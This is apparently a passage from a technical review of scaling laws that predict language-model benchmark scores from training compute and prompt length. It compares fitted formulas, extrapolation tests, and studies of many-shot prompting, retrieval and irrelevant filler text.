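The first requirement is more levels of training compute, preferably from one family of models with the same training data and architecture. If the fit had included Llama-2-70B, a prediction for 2 × 10^24 FLOP would multiply any error in the largest model's plateau by about 1.4 instead of 4.8. With three levels, researchers could also fit the curve to two and use the third to check its shape. Five or six levels, spread over at least two orders of magnitude, would let them hold some out and still have enough to fit the curve.

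The models also need to differ widely in ability. Given Llama-2-7B's average gain from three demonstrations, a model that scores 0.65 on the common-sense questions without demonstrations would score 0.95 with them under the product and 0.81 under the sum. That gap would be clear even with a few hundred questions.

Every model should get the same prompts, and most of the prompt lengths should be where scores are still rising. Most of Montgomery and colleagues' settings are on the plateau or past the limit. In translation, nearly all the gain comes from the first demonstration, so the fitted β depends mainly on two settings, much as α depends on two models. Demonstrations of different lengths would add points between those two settings. For multiple-choice questions, researchers could compare the probabilities the model gives each option, so that a wrongly formatted answer does not count as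 a lack of knowledge.

After getting a first set of results, researchers can choose further tests by how much the candidate formulas disagree. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) describes a similar method for fitting scaling laws on a limited budget. It selects the next experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty in the region of interest, including disagreement between fits that extrapolate differently. For a product and a sum, the disagreement equals the stronger model's lead multiplied by the percentage gain from a longer prompt, so the most useful tests compare a weak model with a strong one, each on a very short prompt and a long one.

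Researchers should hold out whole curves rather than scattered records. Leaving out one record of the 16k version tests very little if the fit still includes the 8k and 32k versions of the same model with the same prompt. Leaving out every score of one base model would test the compute term. To test how the terms combine, researchers could reveal only that model's score without demonstrations and predict the rest of its curve. A product would scale up the other models' curve to match that score, while a sum would shift it, so an error in α would not affect the comparison. Researchers should fit all the rival forms to the same data, with the same number of constants where possible and an equally thorough search.

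The constants and forecasts also need uncertainty intervals. One way to get them is to draw a new set of questions at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, then recompute all the average scores and refit the formula. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much α and the forecasts depend on the choice of questions. The draw has to be over questions, not records, because all the records share the same questions.

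Mlodozeniec and Frei give an algorithm for finding the range of forecasts from constants that fit nearly as well as the best ones. It divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the lowest error that any point in a box could have, and discards the boxes that cannot contain a good fit. It then repeats this on smaller and smaller boxes until it has narrow bounds on the forecast. The calculation is easy if raising any constant can only raise the predictions. The four-constant version of the product formula has this property for prompts within the limit, provided that C₀ and n₀ are the smallest values in the data, so the method should work for it with little change.

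Such intervals and tests are not standard practice. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* covers 51 papers on scaling laws, 45 of which give a quantified law. Only 28 describe how they fitted the curve, 19 provide analysis code, and 17 provide scores or model checkpoints. Most do not report meaningful validation of the law. Montgomery and colleagues reported more than most, since they released code and published average scores for every checkpoint. However, their tables are not enough for an exact refit, because they list the number of demonstrations but not the average prompt lengths used in the fit.

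New fits in the same survey show how the choice of models can determine a result. They estimate the best number of training tokens per parameter from different subsets of the survey's runs. For training compute above 10^22 FLOP, the estimate was below 18 when the subset included only models with a ratio of 18 or less, and above 22 when it included only models with a ratio of 22 or more.

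## Studies that vary training compute alone

Montgomery and colleagues fitted their compute factor to only two levels of training compute, too few to check its shape. Other researchers have measured task scores at many more levels while keeping the prompt format fixed. Their results show whether a smooth curve with a ceiling reasonably describes how a score changes with training compute.

### A direct law for accuracy

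Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. All but a set of comparison runs used the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The researchers tested the models on twelve benchmarks, including science questions, trivia, school mathematics and programming. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they predict the accuracy Q from training compute alone:

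−log Q = A/C^α, or equivalently Q = exp(−A/C^α)

A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is S-shaped, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. Krajewski and colleagues rejected a plain power law for accuracy because it can only bend one way, whereas scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag first rise at an increasing rate and then level off. Taking the logarithm again gives log(−log Q) = log A − α·log C, which is a straight line in log C. Both constants can therefore be fitted by ordinary least squares, without the search bounds that influenced Montgomery and colleagues' constants.

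A floor of 0 is wrong for multiple-choice questions, so on those benchmarks the law applies to a rescaled score:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

Q_random is the score from guessing. For most of the multiple-choice benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues measured it by training ten tiny models, each with less than 10^17 FLOP, and averaging their scores. The result for ARC-Easy was 0.29, so an accuracy of 0.70 becomes 0.58 after rescaling. They fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores are mostly noise.

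The law was fitted to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP and then used to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The mean absolute error over the twelve benchmarks was 0.020. It was lowest on the SciQ science questions, at 0.005, and highest on GSM8K, at 0.056. A more flexible curve with six constants had a slightly higher mean error of 0.025. As in earlier studies, averages over benchmarks were easier to predict. The error for the mean score on ten of the benchmarks was 0.012, while the errors on those ten individually averaged about 0.017.

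This is far better evidence for a smooth compute factor than the Llama-2 scores, because the fitted runs span a factor of 2,000 in compute. But the forecasts extend less than one order of magnitude beyond those runs, to models trained in the same way. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4, a collection of web pages, the law still fitted the eight benchmarks on which the models scored well above chance, but the models stayed at chance on mathematics and programming. C does not account for this effect of the training data, so the constants describe one data mixture.

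To account for how the compute was divided, the researchers also replaced C with the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The mean error was 0.018 on held-out runs, including all runs with 160 tokens per parameter. Solving for Q gives exp(−A/N^α) × exp(−B/D^β), a product of two saturating terms. In this case, multiplying such terms predicts task scores well, although both inputs belong to training.

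### Two ways to approach the ceiling

Like the compute factor 1 − exp(−a·C^α), Krajewski and colleagues' curve rises from 0 to 1, but it stays near 0 for longer. As it approaches 1, the remaining gap shrinks as a power law, roughly A/C^α, instead of exponentially. Unlike the simpler power-law curve 1 − a·x^(−α), the curve never turns negative.

The table shows what this means for GSM8K. The middle column uses their published fit, and the right column is a compute factor chosen to pass through the same scores at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. (The fit has α = 0.373 and log A = 18.63. The published table appears to list exp(−α) under "A" and log A under "alpha", since the law gives plausible accuracies only when read that way.)

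| Training compute (FLOP) | exp(−A/C^α) | 1 − exp(−a·C^α) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| 10^21 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 10^22 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| 10^23 | 0.719 | 0.886 |
| 10^24 | 0.869 | 0.9995 |

Halfway between the two matched points on a logarithmic scale, the curves differ by only 0.024, less than the forecasting error on this benchmark. One order of magnitude further on, they differ by 0.17. A score of 0.9 takes about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP on the exponential curve and 2.1 × 10^24 on the other, nearly 20 times as much.

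Krajewski and colleagues did not fit the exponential form, so their results don't rule it out. They tested whether the ceiling should be 1, since some benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions on which even a perfect model would be marked wrong. Adding a constant E to the right-hand side of the law lowers the ceiling to exp(−E). The fitted ceiling stayed at 1 for seven benchmarks. It was 0.903 for PIQA, where the forecasting error fell from 0.015 to 0.002, and 0.912 for HellaSwag, where the error fell from 0.030 to 0.008.

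For WebQS, a set of factual questions, the fitted ceiling was 0.51. Krajewski and colleagues think this value is probably wrong, because the models in the fit were still far from a perfect score. Yet including it reduced the forecasting error from 0.017 to 0.003. A wrong ceiling can evidently improve a short-range forecast, so the accuracy of such a forecast is little evidence about the ceiling.

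### The best scores at each level of compute

Whereas Krajewski and colleagues controlled how every model was trained, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for models from many developers. They used about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and evaluated another 2,400 themselves. Most are post-trained versions of a much smaller number of base models, and each is assigned its base model's training compute.

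Such models differ widely in score at the same compute, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate what the best of them achieve. For each benchmark, they fit a curve that should have 98 percent of the models below it:

q(C) = y₀ + L·σ(a + β·log C)

where σ is the logistic function, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. The fitting method penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data. They avoided the single best score at each level because it can be an outlier. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 0.48 on the hardest questions of MATH, while the next best model with the same base scored 0.08.

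To test whether the boundary holds over time, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods, fitted the boundary on one period and tested it on the next. The last three periods each lasted three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. These four cover graduate-level science, professional knowledge and two kinds of reasoning.

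This result is less precise than it sounds. The share of models at or below the boundary can never exceed 98 percent by more than two points, even if the boundary is far too high, and a shortfall of two points means that twice as many models as intended beat it. A separate measure that accounts for distance from the boundary was also stable on these four benchmarks, which is better evidence. But many of the new models were built on older base models. Versions of Llama-3-8B, for example, appear in all four periods, with 197 in the last. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they checked whether the boundary holds over time and not whether it extrapolates to larger models.

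Compute improves the predictions here, though less than one might expect. Across all six benchmarks, the curve missed the intended share by an average of 2.2 points in the following period, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignores compute.

On the hardest MATH questions, the boundary kept moving up. A separate fit by model size and release date estimates that the best 13-billion-parameter models scored 0.03 at the start of the data and 0.94 at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, the estimate rose from 0.15 to 0.52. These figures hold model size fixed, not compute, and developers have tended to train newer models of a given size on more data, so extra compute probably explains part of the increase but can hardly explain all of it. Among leading models from commercial developers, Zhang, Jin and colleagues found a clear rise in scores with compute on a set of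 difficult science questions but none on MATH.

A factor that depends on C but not on date would give a 2022 model and a 2026 model the same score if they were trained with equal compute. That may be acceptable for knowledge tests, on which base models already scored close to the post-trained boundary. It fails for mathematics and instruction following, where base models scored well below the boundary and post-training made the biggest difference. Extrapolations from Montgomery and colleagues' arithmetic fit are therefore especially likely to become outdated.

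Base models' scores also rose much less consistently with training compute than the best post-trained scores did. A base model trained with more compute often scored lower than one trained with less, as Qwen2.5-0.5B did compared with Gemma-2-2B.

### Tasks without a smooth trend

Krajewski and colleagues found a usable curve for all twelve of their benchmarks, while Lourie and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found smooth and predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks. The results differ partly because Lourie and colleagues related scores to loss, not compute, and counted a task as predictable if its scores followed a straight line after a transformation of the loss. Some of the other 28 tasks showed a sudden rise that an S-shaped curve describes better, and a saturating factor might fit those. A saturating factor cannot fit the tasks on which scores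 fell as the loss improved, or rose and then fell.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks and excluded runs that scored near chance, where much of the irregular behaviour occurs. They acknowledge that each task has a minimum compute below which extrapolation is unreliable.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give an example of what happens below it. They tested Delphi, a family of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP, on GSM8K. Scores stayed close to zero until about 10^22 FLOP, and the largest model scored 0.259. A sigmoid in compute fitted to the models with up to 10^20 FLOP predicted a score 13 points too low. Including models of up to 10^22 FLOP barely helped, as the error was still 12 points. At 10^22 FLOP, where Delphi was only starting to improve, Krajewski and colleagues'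 law gives 0.46 for their own models. A tenth of their training data was mathematical reasoning, which is probably a large part of the difference.

A trend can also change with how researchers measure it. The two studies in which Lourie and colleagues found conflicting trends on CommonsenseQA shared ten tasks and some training data. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed an upward trend and the other showed none because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. On MMLU, scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

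The studies used different testing software. One package gave five selected demonstrations for every task, while the other varied the number. The packages also differed in how prompts were worded, how many answer options some tasks had, and whether a model had to choose from listed options or complete a sentence. Lourie and colleagues excluded a set of questions on social situations because one package had wrong answer labels for them. The comparison shows that a curve measured with one set-up may not carry over to another. It can't show which difference was responsible, because several of them changed at once, along with the architecture.

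Changing the text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, which tests conversational question answering, RedPajama appeared to be better training data than C4 when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on one text collection, and worse when they measured it on another. A law that predicts accuracy directly from compute avoids this problem because it doesn't require measuring loss.

### Predicting through loss

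The alternative is to go through loss in two steps, as Gadre and colleagues did. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls this the traditional approach. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, worked it out for individual multiple-choice tasks, using the loss on the text of the correct answer:

1. L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E
2. Acc(L) = b + a/(1 + exp(−k·(L − L₀)))

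The second equation is an S-shaped curve, whereas Gadre and colleagues used an exponential. As in their version, the irreducible loss, E, limits the score. The loss data therefore help determine the ceiling, Acc(E), which may be below 1.

Bhagia and colleagues used a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters each, to predict the task accuracy of two larger models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 3.2 percent of the compute used for the 7-billion-parameter target and 1.3 percent of that used for the 13-billion-parameter one. The targets used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run. Over eight tasks, the predicted accuracies were off by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 points for the larger, and on four of the tasks the error was below 2 points for both.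 When they predicted accuracy directly from parameter count and training tokens, without predicting the loss first, the average error exceeded 30 points.

Krajewski and colleagues got the opposite result. Their direct law had a mean error of 0.015, compared with 0.044 and 0.047 for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the difference to the second step, which can amplify an error from the first. However, the reported averages match the individual results for only five multiple-choice benchmarks, so the comparison seems to leave out the other seven. The two-step curves also fitted the training runs less closely on average than the direct law did, so part of their disadvantage was present before any extrapolation.

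The tests also differed greatly in difficulty and in the compute they required. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 6.7. According to their list of experiments, the runs available for the main fit add up to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, almost 90 percent of the compute of their largest model. They could have used fewer runs, since the errors on most benchmarks stayed low when they lowered the cutoff. But a direct law needs models that already score above chance, and on a hard benchmark those models take a lot of compute to train. A two-step forecast can make some use of small models, because the loss on the correct answer can improve while accuracy is still at chance.

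The direct law works for any kind of score. The two-step method requires a loss, and Krajewski and colleagues point out that it is not obvious which loss to use for programming problems, where many different answers are correct. The two-step method also depends on accurate measurements of loss. Bhagia and colleagues found that its errors were larger on tasks whose loss fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a run, with a correlation of 0.82.

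They also repeated the first step with compute, C, in place of N and D. This fit the ladder models less well but predicted the targets slightly better on average, with relative errors in the loss of about 4.4 and 5.9 percent instead of 5.2 and 6.6 percent. Predictions from C were worse on MMLU and better on both ARC benchmarks. These results agree with the earlier estimate that C is a fair summary of N and D for models of ordinary proportions, at least within one family.

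Loss is a good intermediate step between compute and task scores only while the training data stay the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and others that, when the data are fixed, loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale, architecture and even tokenizer.

Researchers still use the two-step method. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a predicted average of 0.3837 over many tasks, against an observed 0.3865. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network that extends a model's accuracy curve from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network beat logistic scaling laws by 44 percent over 66 tasks. Such a predictor may be more accurate, but it has no compute factor to reuse in another formula.

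### What a fixed prompt hides

For models that share a training recipe and score above chance, these studies support a compute factor that rises smoothly and levels off. They don't specifically support the exponential approach to the ceiling, and the best-documented alternative curve approaches it much more slowly. Several of the studies also needed a floor above 0 or a ceiling below 1, and Montgomery and colleagues' formula allows neither.

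None of the studies can show how compute combines with context, because a fixed prompt turns the context factor into a constant. If every prompt has length n₀, the product formula becomes

P = g(n₀) × f(C)

which is a curve in C with a ceiling of g(n₀). A sum would give a curve in C shifted upwards, and a sum of log-odds would give one shifted along the log-odds scale. A researcher who sees only one of these curves can fit it with any of the three rules by adjusting f. Even the fitted ceiling of 0.912 on HellaSwag is ambiguous. It could reflect faulty questions, a prompt that limits every model to that score, or the wrong curve for compute.

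Combining studies that used different prompts would not solve the problem, since their models and test software differ as well. The same models have to face several values of the second input. Krajewski and colleagues did this for one input other than context, the number of attempts k that a model gets at a programming problem. With Q now the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, they used

log(−log Q) = log A + α·log C + β·log k + δ·log C·log k

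Here α is negative because −log Q shrinks as compute grows. They included the last term because extra attempts reduced −log Q more steeply in models with more compute. When they fitted the formula to runs below 6 × 10^21 FLOP with up to 32 attempts, its mean error on the held-out results was 0.028. They could estimate δ only because they had scores for many values of k at each level of compute.

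## Studies that vary the prompt alone

Researchers can isolate the context factor by changing only the prompt given to one model. In Montgomery and colleagues' formula, a longer prompt raises the predicted score until the limit penalty outweighs the benefit. Many experiments with demonstrations and retrieved documents give curves like this. But scores can fall long before the prompt reaches the limit, depending on what the prompt contains.

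### What the context factor measures

Length and useful information grew together in Montgomery and colleagues' prompts, so their context factor measures the net effect of adding demonstrations, with tokens as the unit. If extra demonstrations help but the added length does equal harm, the curve is flat, just as it would be if neither had any effect. The formula fits both cases equally well, but padding the prompt with unrelated text would lower the score only in the first case.

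Tokens are also an awkward unit for measuring demonstrations. The arithmetic fit gives a 1,000-token prompt a context factor of 0.98, whether it contains sixteen short solved problems from DeepMind Mathematics or four to five longer ones from GSM8K. If the number of examples matters more than their length, these two prompts should have different factors.

### Many demonstrations

On Montgomery and colleagues' three tasks, the fitted context factor levels off within roughly 1,000 tokens. By contrast, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that on many datasets with large sets of possible labels, scores were still rising with thousands of demonstrations. A likely reason is that a small number of demonstrations can't cover all the labels. With 150 possible labels, for example, 15 demonstrations can show at most a tenth of them. A saturating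 term can also describe this slower rise, with different constants.

The effect of choosing demonstrations well is harder to fit. When Bertsch and colleagues retrieved suitable examples for each question, scores were high even with short prompts, but further examples added less. Two prompts of equal length can therefore get different scores even when all their demonstrations come from the same dataset. Order matters too, as grouping the examples by label lowered performance. Bertsch and colleagues also concluded that the gains did not come from processing many examples together, so a model may not need a long context to encode them. This suggests that performance depends on which examples the model can draw on, and that length is only a rough proxy for that.

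*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) compared eleven open-weight models on prompts of 1k to 64k tokens. On classification, every model improved as the number of demonstrations grew. On summarisation, most models improved with longer prompts, but the gains slowed, particularly for smaller models such as Llama-3.1-8B. According to the paper, the scores of a model with robust long-context ability should never fall as the prompt grows, whereas Montgomery and colleagues' formula assumes this of every model.

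### Retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Yue, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation*, studied this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which has a context limit of 1 million tokens. Most of their questions required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They varied three inputs:

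- the number of documents k, from 0 to 1,000, each cut off at 1,024 words or so
- the number of demonstrations m, from 0 to 256, each with its own k documents
- the number of rounds n, up to 5, in which the model asks itself a simpler sub-question, receives more documents and answers it

Each demonstration has its own documents, so a prompt with 10 documents and 8 demonstrations contains 90 documents. Yue and colleagues set budgets for the total number of input tokens over all rounds, which can exceed the context limit. For each budget, they tried many combinations of k, m and n and recorded the best score. The table gives the best accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the four main datasets.

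| Token budget | Documents only | Documents and demonstrations, one round | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.465 | 0.505 | 0.438 |
| 32k | 0.480 | 0.514 | 0.568 |
| 128k | 0.484 | 0.531 | 0.746 |
| 1M | – | 0.533 | 0.764 |
| 5M | – | – | 0.769 |

Adding documents alone soon stopped helping, but using the same token budget better brought large gains. With the same model and a budget of 128k tokens, the best accuracy ranged from 0.484 to 0.746, depending on how the tokens were used. A context factor based only on the number of tokens cannot represent this difference.

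Yue and colleagues describe the best score as rising almost linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, up to about 1 million tokens, but the accuracies look more like a saturating curve. Averaged over the four datasets, the best accuracy is 0.422 at 16k tokens, 0.552 at 128k, 0.578 at 1 million and 0.582 at 5 million. The eightfold increase from 16k to 128k adds 0.130, while the eightfold increase from 128k to 1 million adds only 0.026.

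These best scores cannot fall as the budget grows, because any combination that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. They therefore don't show that longer prompts are harmless. With the settings fixed, performance peaked at 100 to 500 documents, and single-round prompts did best at around 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the context limit. On the simpler questions in Natural Questions, accuracy peaked at 0.546 with 20 documents and then declined.

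The retrieval results suggest why. As the search returned more documents, it found a larger share of those needed for an answer, reaching nearly 100 percent at about 1,000 documents. Measures that also reward ranking the needed documents highly stopped improving at around 100 documents. Past that point, the search added a few useful documents and many useless ones.

### The computation allocation model

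To choose k, m and n without testing every combination, Yue and colleagues fitted what they call a computation allocation model. Its constants, estimated by least squares, are specific to Gemini 1.5 Flash. A prediction takes five steps:

1. Measure how informative the context is for the task. Test the model with the question alone, with one document, and with one demonstration. The gain from the document is i_doc, and the gain from the demonstration is i_shot.
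2. Calculate a slope for each input: 0.325 − 0.067·i_doc for documents, 0.101 − 0.008·i_shot for demonstrations and 0.177 for rounds.
3. Multiply each slope by the logarithm of its input, add the results and subtract 0.730. This gives a number x. (To avoid taking the logarithm of 0, add 0.01 to each input first.)
4. Convert x into a score with the S-shaped curve 3.30/(1 + exp(−1.81·(x + 0.46))) − 2.18.
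5. Repeat this for all combinations that fit the token budget, and pick the one with the highest predicted score.

The predicted score is in standard deviations from the dataset's average. With one demonstration, one round and no adjustment for informativeness, doubling the number of documents from 10 to 20 raises the prediction from 0.15 to 0.40, while doubling it from 100 to 200 raises the prediction only from 0.80 to 0.90. The adjustment is negative, so the more the first document helps on a task, the less each doubling adds.

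With the constant set to 0.01, adding the first document multiplies the shifted input by 101, so it counts about as much as going from 1 document to 100. A different constant would give the first document a different weight.

After excluding the highest and lowest outliers, Yue and colleagues found that the model explains 90 percent of the variance in the standardised scores, with a typical error of about 0.29 standard deviations. Without the measure of informativeness, the model explains 87 percent, so most of its explanatory power comes from the counts. The scores are standardised for each dataset, so the model can rank settings on a new task but cannot predict accuracy there without an estimate of the task's mean and spread.

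Yue and colleagues also tested whether the model could choose good settings. They fitted the constants on all but one dataset, measured the informativeness on the remaining one, and used the model to choose settings for a budget of 1 million tokens. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the chosen settings gave an accuracy of 0.749, compared with 0.764 for the best settings in the search and 0.516 for a baseline with eight demonstrations. On MuSiQue, the figures were 0.293, 0.305 and 0.169. On average, the chosen settings achieved 96.6 percent of the best performance. The baseline scored about as well as the best single-round prompts, so much of the advantage over it probably came from using several rounds.

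For longer budgets, the constants were fitted to shorter prompts. The settings chosen this way fell 2.8 percent short of the best performance when extrapolating from 128k to 1 million tokens, and 5.6 percent short when extrapolating from 1 million to 5 million. Extrapolating from 32k to 128k was also difficult, because the best strategy changes from one round to several in that range. These figures don't measure errors in predicted scores, since a model can pick good settings even if it predicts their scores badly.

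Because the allocation model sums logarithms, it in effect multiplies powers of k, m and n, and it then applies one saturating curve to the product. More of one input can therefore make up for less of another. Before the adjustment for informativeness, nine times as many demonstrations compensate for halving the number of documents. Montgomery and colleagues' formula instead saturates each input separately before multiplying, so a weak factor limits the score whatever the other one is.

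The S-shaped curve also means that adding more of one input increases the gain from another at low scores and reduces it at high ones. The switch happens about half a standard deviation below a dataset's average score, so in most settings more documents reduce the gain from more demonstrations. Yue and colleagues did not compare their formula with a product of saturating terms, so its good fit doesn't rule out such a product. The formula doesn't include training compute because they fitted it to only one language model.

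Both formulas predict that more context always helps. In the allocation model, every slope is positive unless a first document or demonstration raises the score by several standard deviations. The model therefore cannot reproduce the falling scores that Yue and colleagues observed with very many documents.

### Different content at the same length

Montgomery and colleagues' own data include a large decline within the context limit. On RULER, the score of the 128k version of Llama-2-7B fell from 0.776 at 4k tokens to 0.129 at 128k, dropping by about 0.11 with each of the first three doublings in length. The same checkpoint's score hardly declined on prompts full of demonstrations, and the table shows this pattern for both model sizes.

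| Test | 7B, short | 7B, long | 13B, short | 13B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.136 | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.153 |
| Common sense | 0.490 | 0.486 | 0.634 | 0.612 |
| Translation | 0.145 | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.154 |
| RULER | 0.776 | 0.439 | 0.819 | 0.484 |

The short prompts have 4,000 to 5,000 tokens and the long ones 32,000 to 39,000. For the first three tasks, the short prompts contain 63 demonstrations and the long ones 511. The model and the lengths are nearly the same in every row, so the difference in the declines must come from the content of the prompts and what the task requires the model to do with it.

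A likely explanation is the position of the useful information in the prompt. A prompt with 511 demonstrations still has several right before the question, and a few are enough. On RULER, the needed facts can be far from the question, surrounded by irrelevant text. The context factor that Montgomery and colleagues fitted therefore describes an unusually favourable way to fill a prompt.

### Irrelevant and blank text

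RULER makes the relevant facts harder to find as the text grows. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove this difficulty. They split short problems into the evidence and the question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens between them. They separately checked whether the model could copy out the evidence and the question exactly. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B still copied both exactly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

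They then replaced the essays with blank space and, in another experiment, masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. Accuracy still fell. The table shows the masked-filler results for Llama-3.1-8B and for Mistral-7B, which has a context limit of 32k tokens.

| Model and task | No filler | 3,750 tokens | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.844 | 0.828 | 0.818 | 0.665 |
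| Llama, MMLU | 0.628 | 0.515 | 0.469 | 0.473 | 0.417 |
| Llama, programming | 0.573 | 0.518 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.073 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.645 | 0.624 | 0.597 | 0.563 | 0.494 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 0.538 | 0.491 | 0.463 | 0.428 | 0.420 |

Du and colleagues conclude that length alone does harm, which isn't quite accurate for models with rotary position embedding. Attention in these models depends on the distances between tokens, so masked filler in front of the whole prompt would leave the calculation unchanged. Length has to act through either larger distances between the useful tokens or additional tokens that compete for attention. Masking the filler leaves only the distance. A further experiment added tokens without the extra distance by putting blank space before the evidence, which stayed next to the question. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Distance and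 additional tokens each seem able to do harm without the other.

Thousands of blanks are also an unusual input. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested various meaningless filler tokens. Accuracy mostly fell as their number grew, which the paper attributes to how rarely long runs of such tokens occur in training text. One small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, improved with up to 256 filler tokens, possibly because they gave it more steps of computation.

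Du and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by shortening the prompt. They had the model copy out the evidence, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only that copy. For problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 0.355 to 0.667, compared with 0.706 on the original short problems.

The larger models tested were more robust. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on GSM8K and lost 4 on MMLU. Mistral lost 30 on GSM8K in the same test.

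### Shorter reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and irrelevant text can affect how many steps they write. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 olympiad mathematics problems and a set of difficult science questions. The table compares the results with those for the problems alone.

| Model | Mathematics score | Science score | Reasoning tokens, mathematics |
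|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.745 → 0.678 | 0.851 → 0.821 | 28,771 → 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.727 → 0.670 | 0.841 → 0.826 | 9,240 → 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.738 → 0.640 | 0.783 → 0.576 | 24,180 → 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.828 → 0.803 | 0.896 → 0.896 | 23,090 → 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.748 → 0.708 | 0.816 → 0.780 | 29,615 → 23,380 |

All five models scored lower on mathematics, although with 400 problems, a 2.5-point drop for a single model could be chance. For the two models examined more closely, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems.

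The models mentioned the plays only briefly before dismissing them, and did not seem confused by them. The main change was that they checked their work less. In Qwen3-32B's reasoning on an easier set of problems, the part up to the first possible answer became 12 percent shorter and the part after it 36 percent shorter. Rodionov and colleagues then took existing reasoning texts, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue under different prompts. The model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens in 21 percent of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46 percent when the prompt also contained 16,000 irrelevant tokens. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the prompt must have caused the difference.

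For a reasoning model, the length of the prompt can change the score by changing the length of the answer. Montgomery and colleagues' formula does not account for this effect, because n_pmt measures only the length of the prompt.

Performance does not always decline, however. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose, and the failure rate stayed within four points. The prose contained no digits, and the model ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so there was less checking for the added text to reduce. With only 100 problems, the test could also have missed a decline of a few points.

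### The strongest models of 2026

Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B are old models, so their declines are weak evidence of what current models can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released in September 2026, reports scores on MRCR, a test in which a model must retrieve a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a long conversation. The model scored 1.000 on prompts of 256k to 512k tokens and 0.963 on prompts of 512k to 1 million, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.915 and 0.738. For finding a passage in a long text, a curve that stays level almost to the limit is now nearly correct for the best model.

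Scores can still decline as the prompt grows on tasks that require more than finding a passage. According to Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 includes a test that fills the prompt with the connections of a network and asks the model to trace paths through it. The reported score falls from 0.911 at 256k tokens to 0.794 at 1 million. A longer prompt contains a larger network, so part of this decline may come from a harder problem.

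Task difficulty also affects scores when prompt length is constant. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and other models on synthetic tasks of 128k tokens. Several did well on the baseline versions, but all of their scores dropped sharply as the tasks became harder. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. Still, a high score on a retrieval test doesn't guarantee that a model can use a long prompt well for other tasks.

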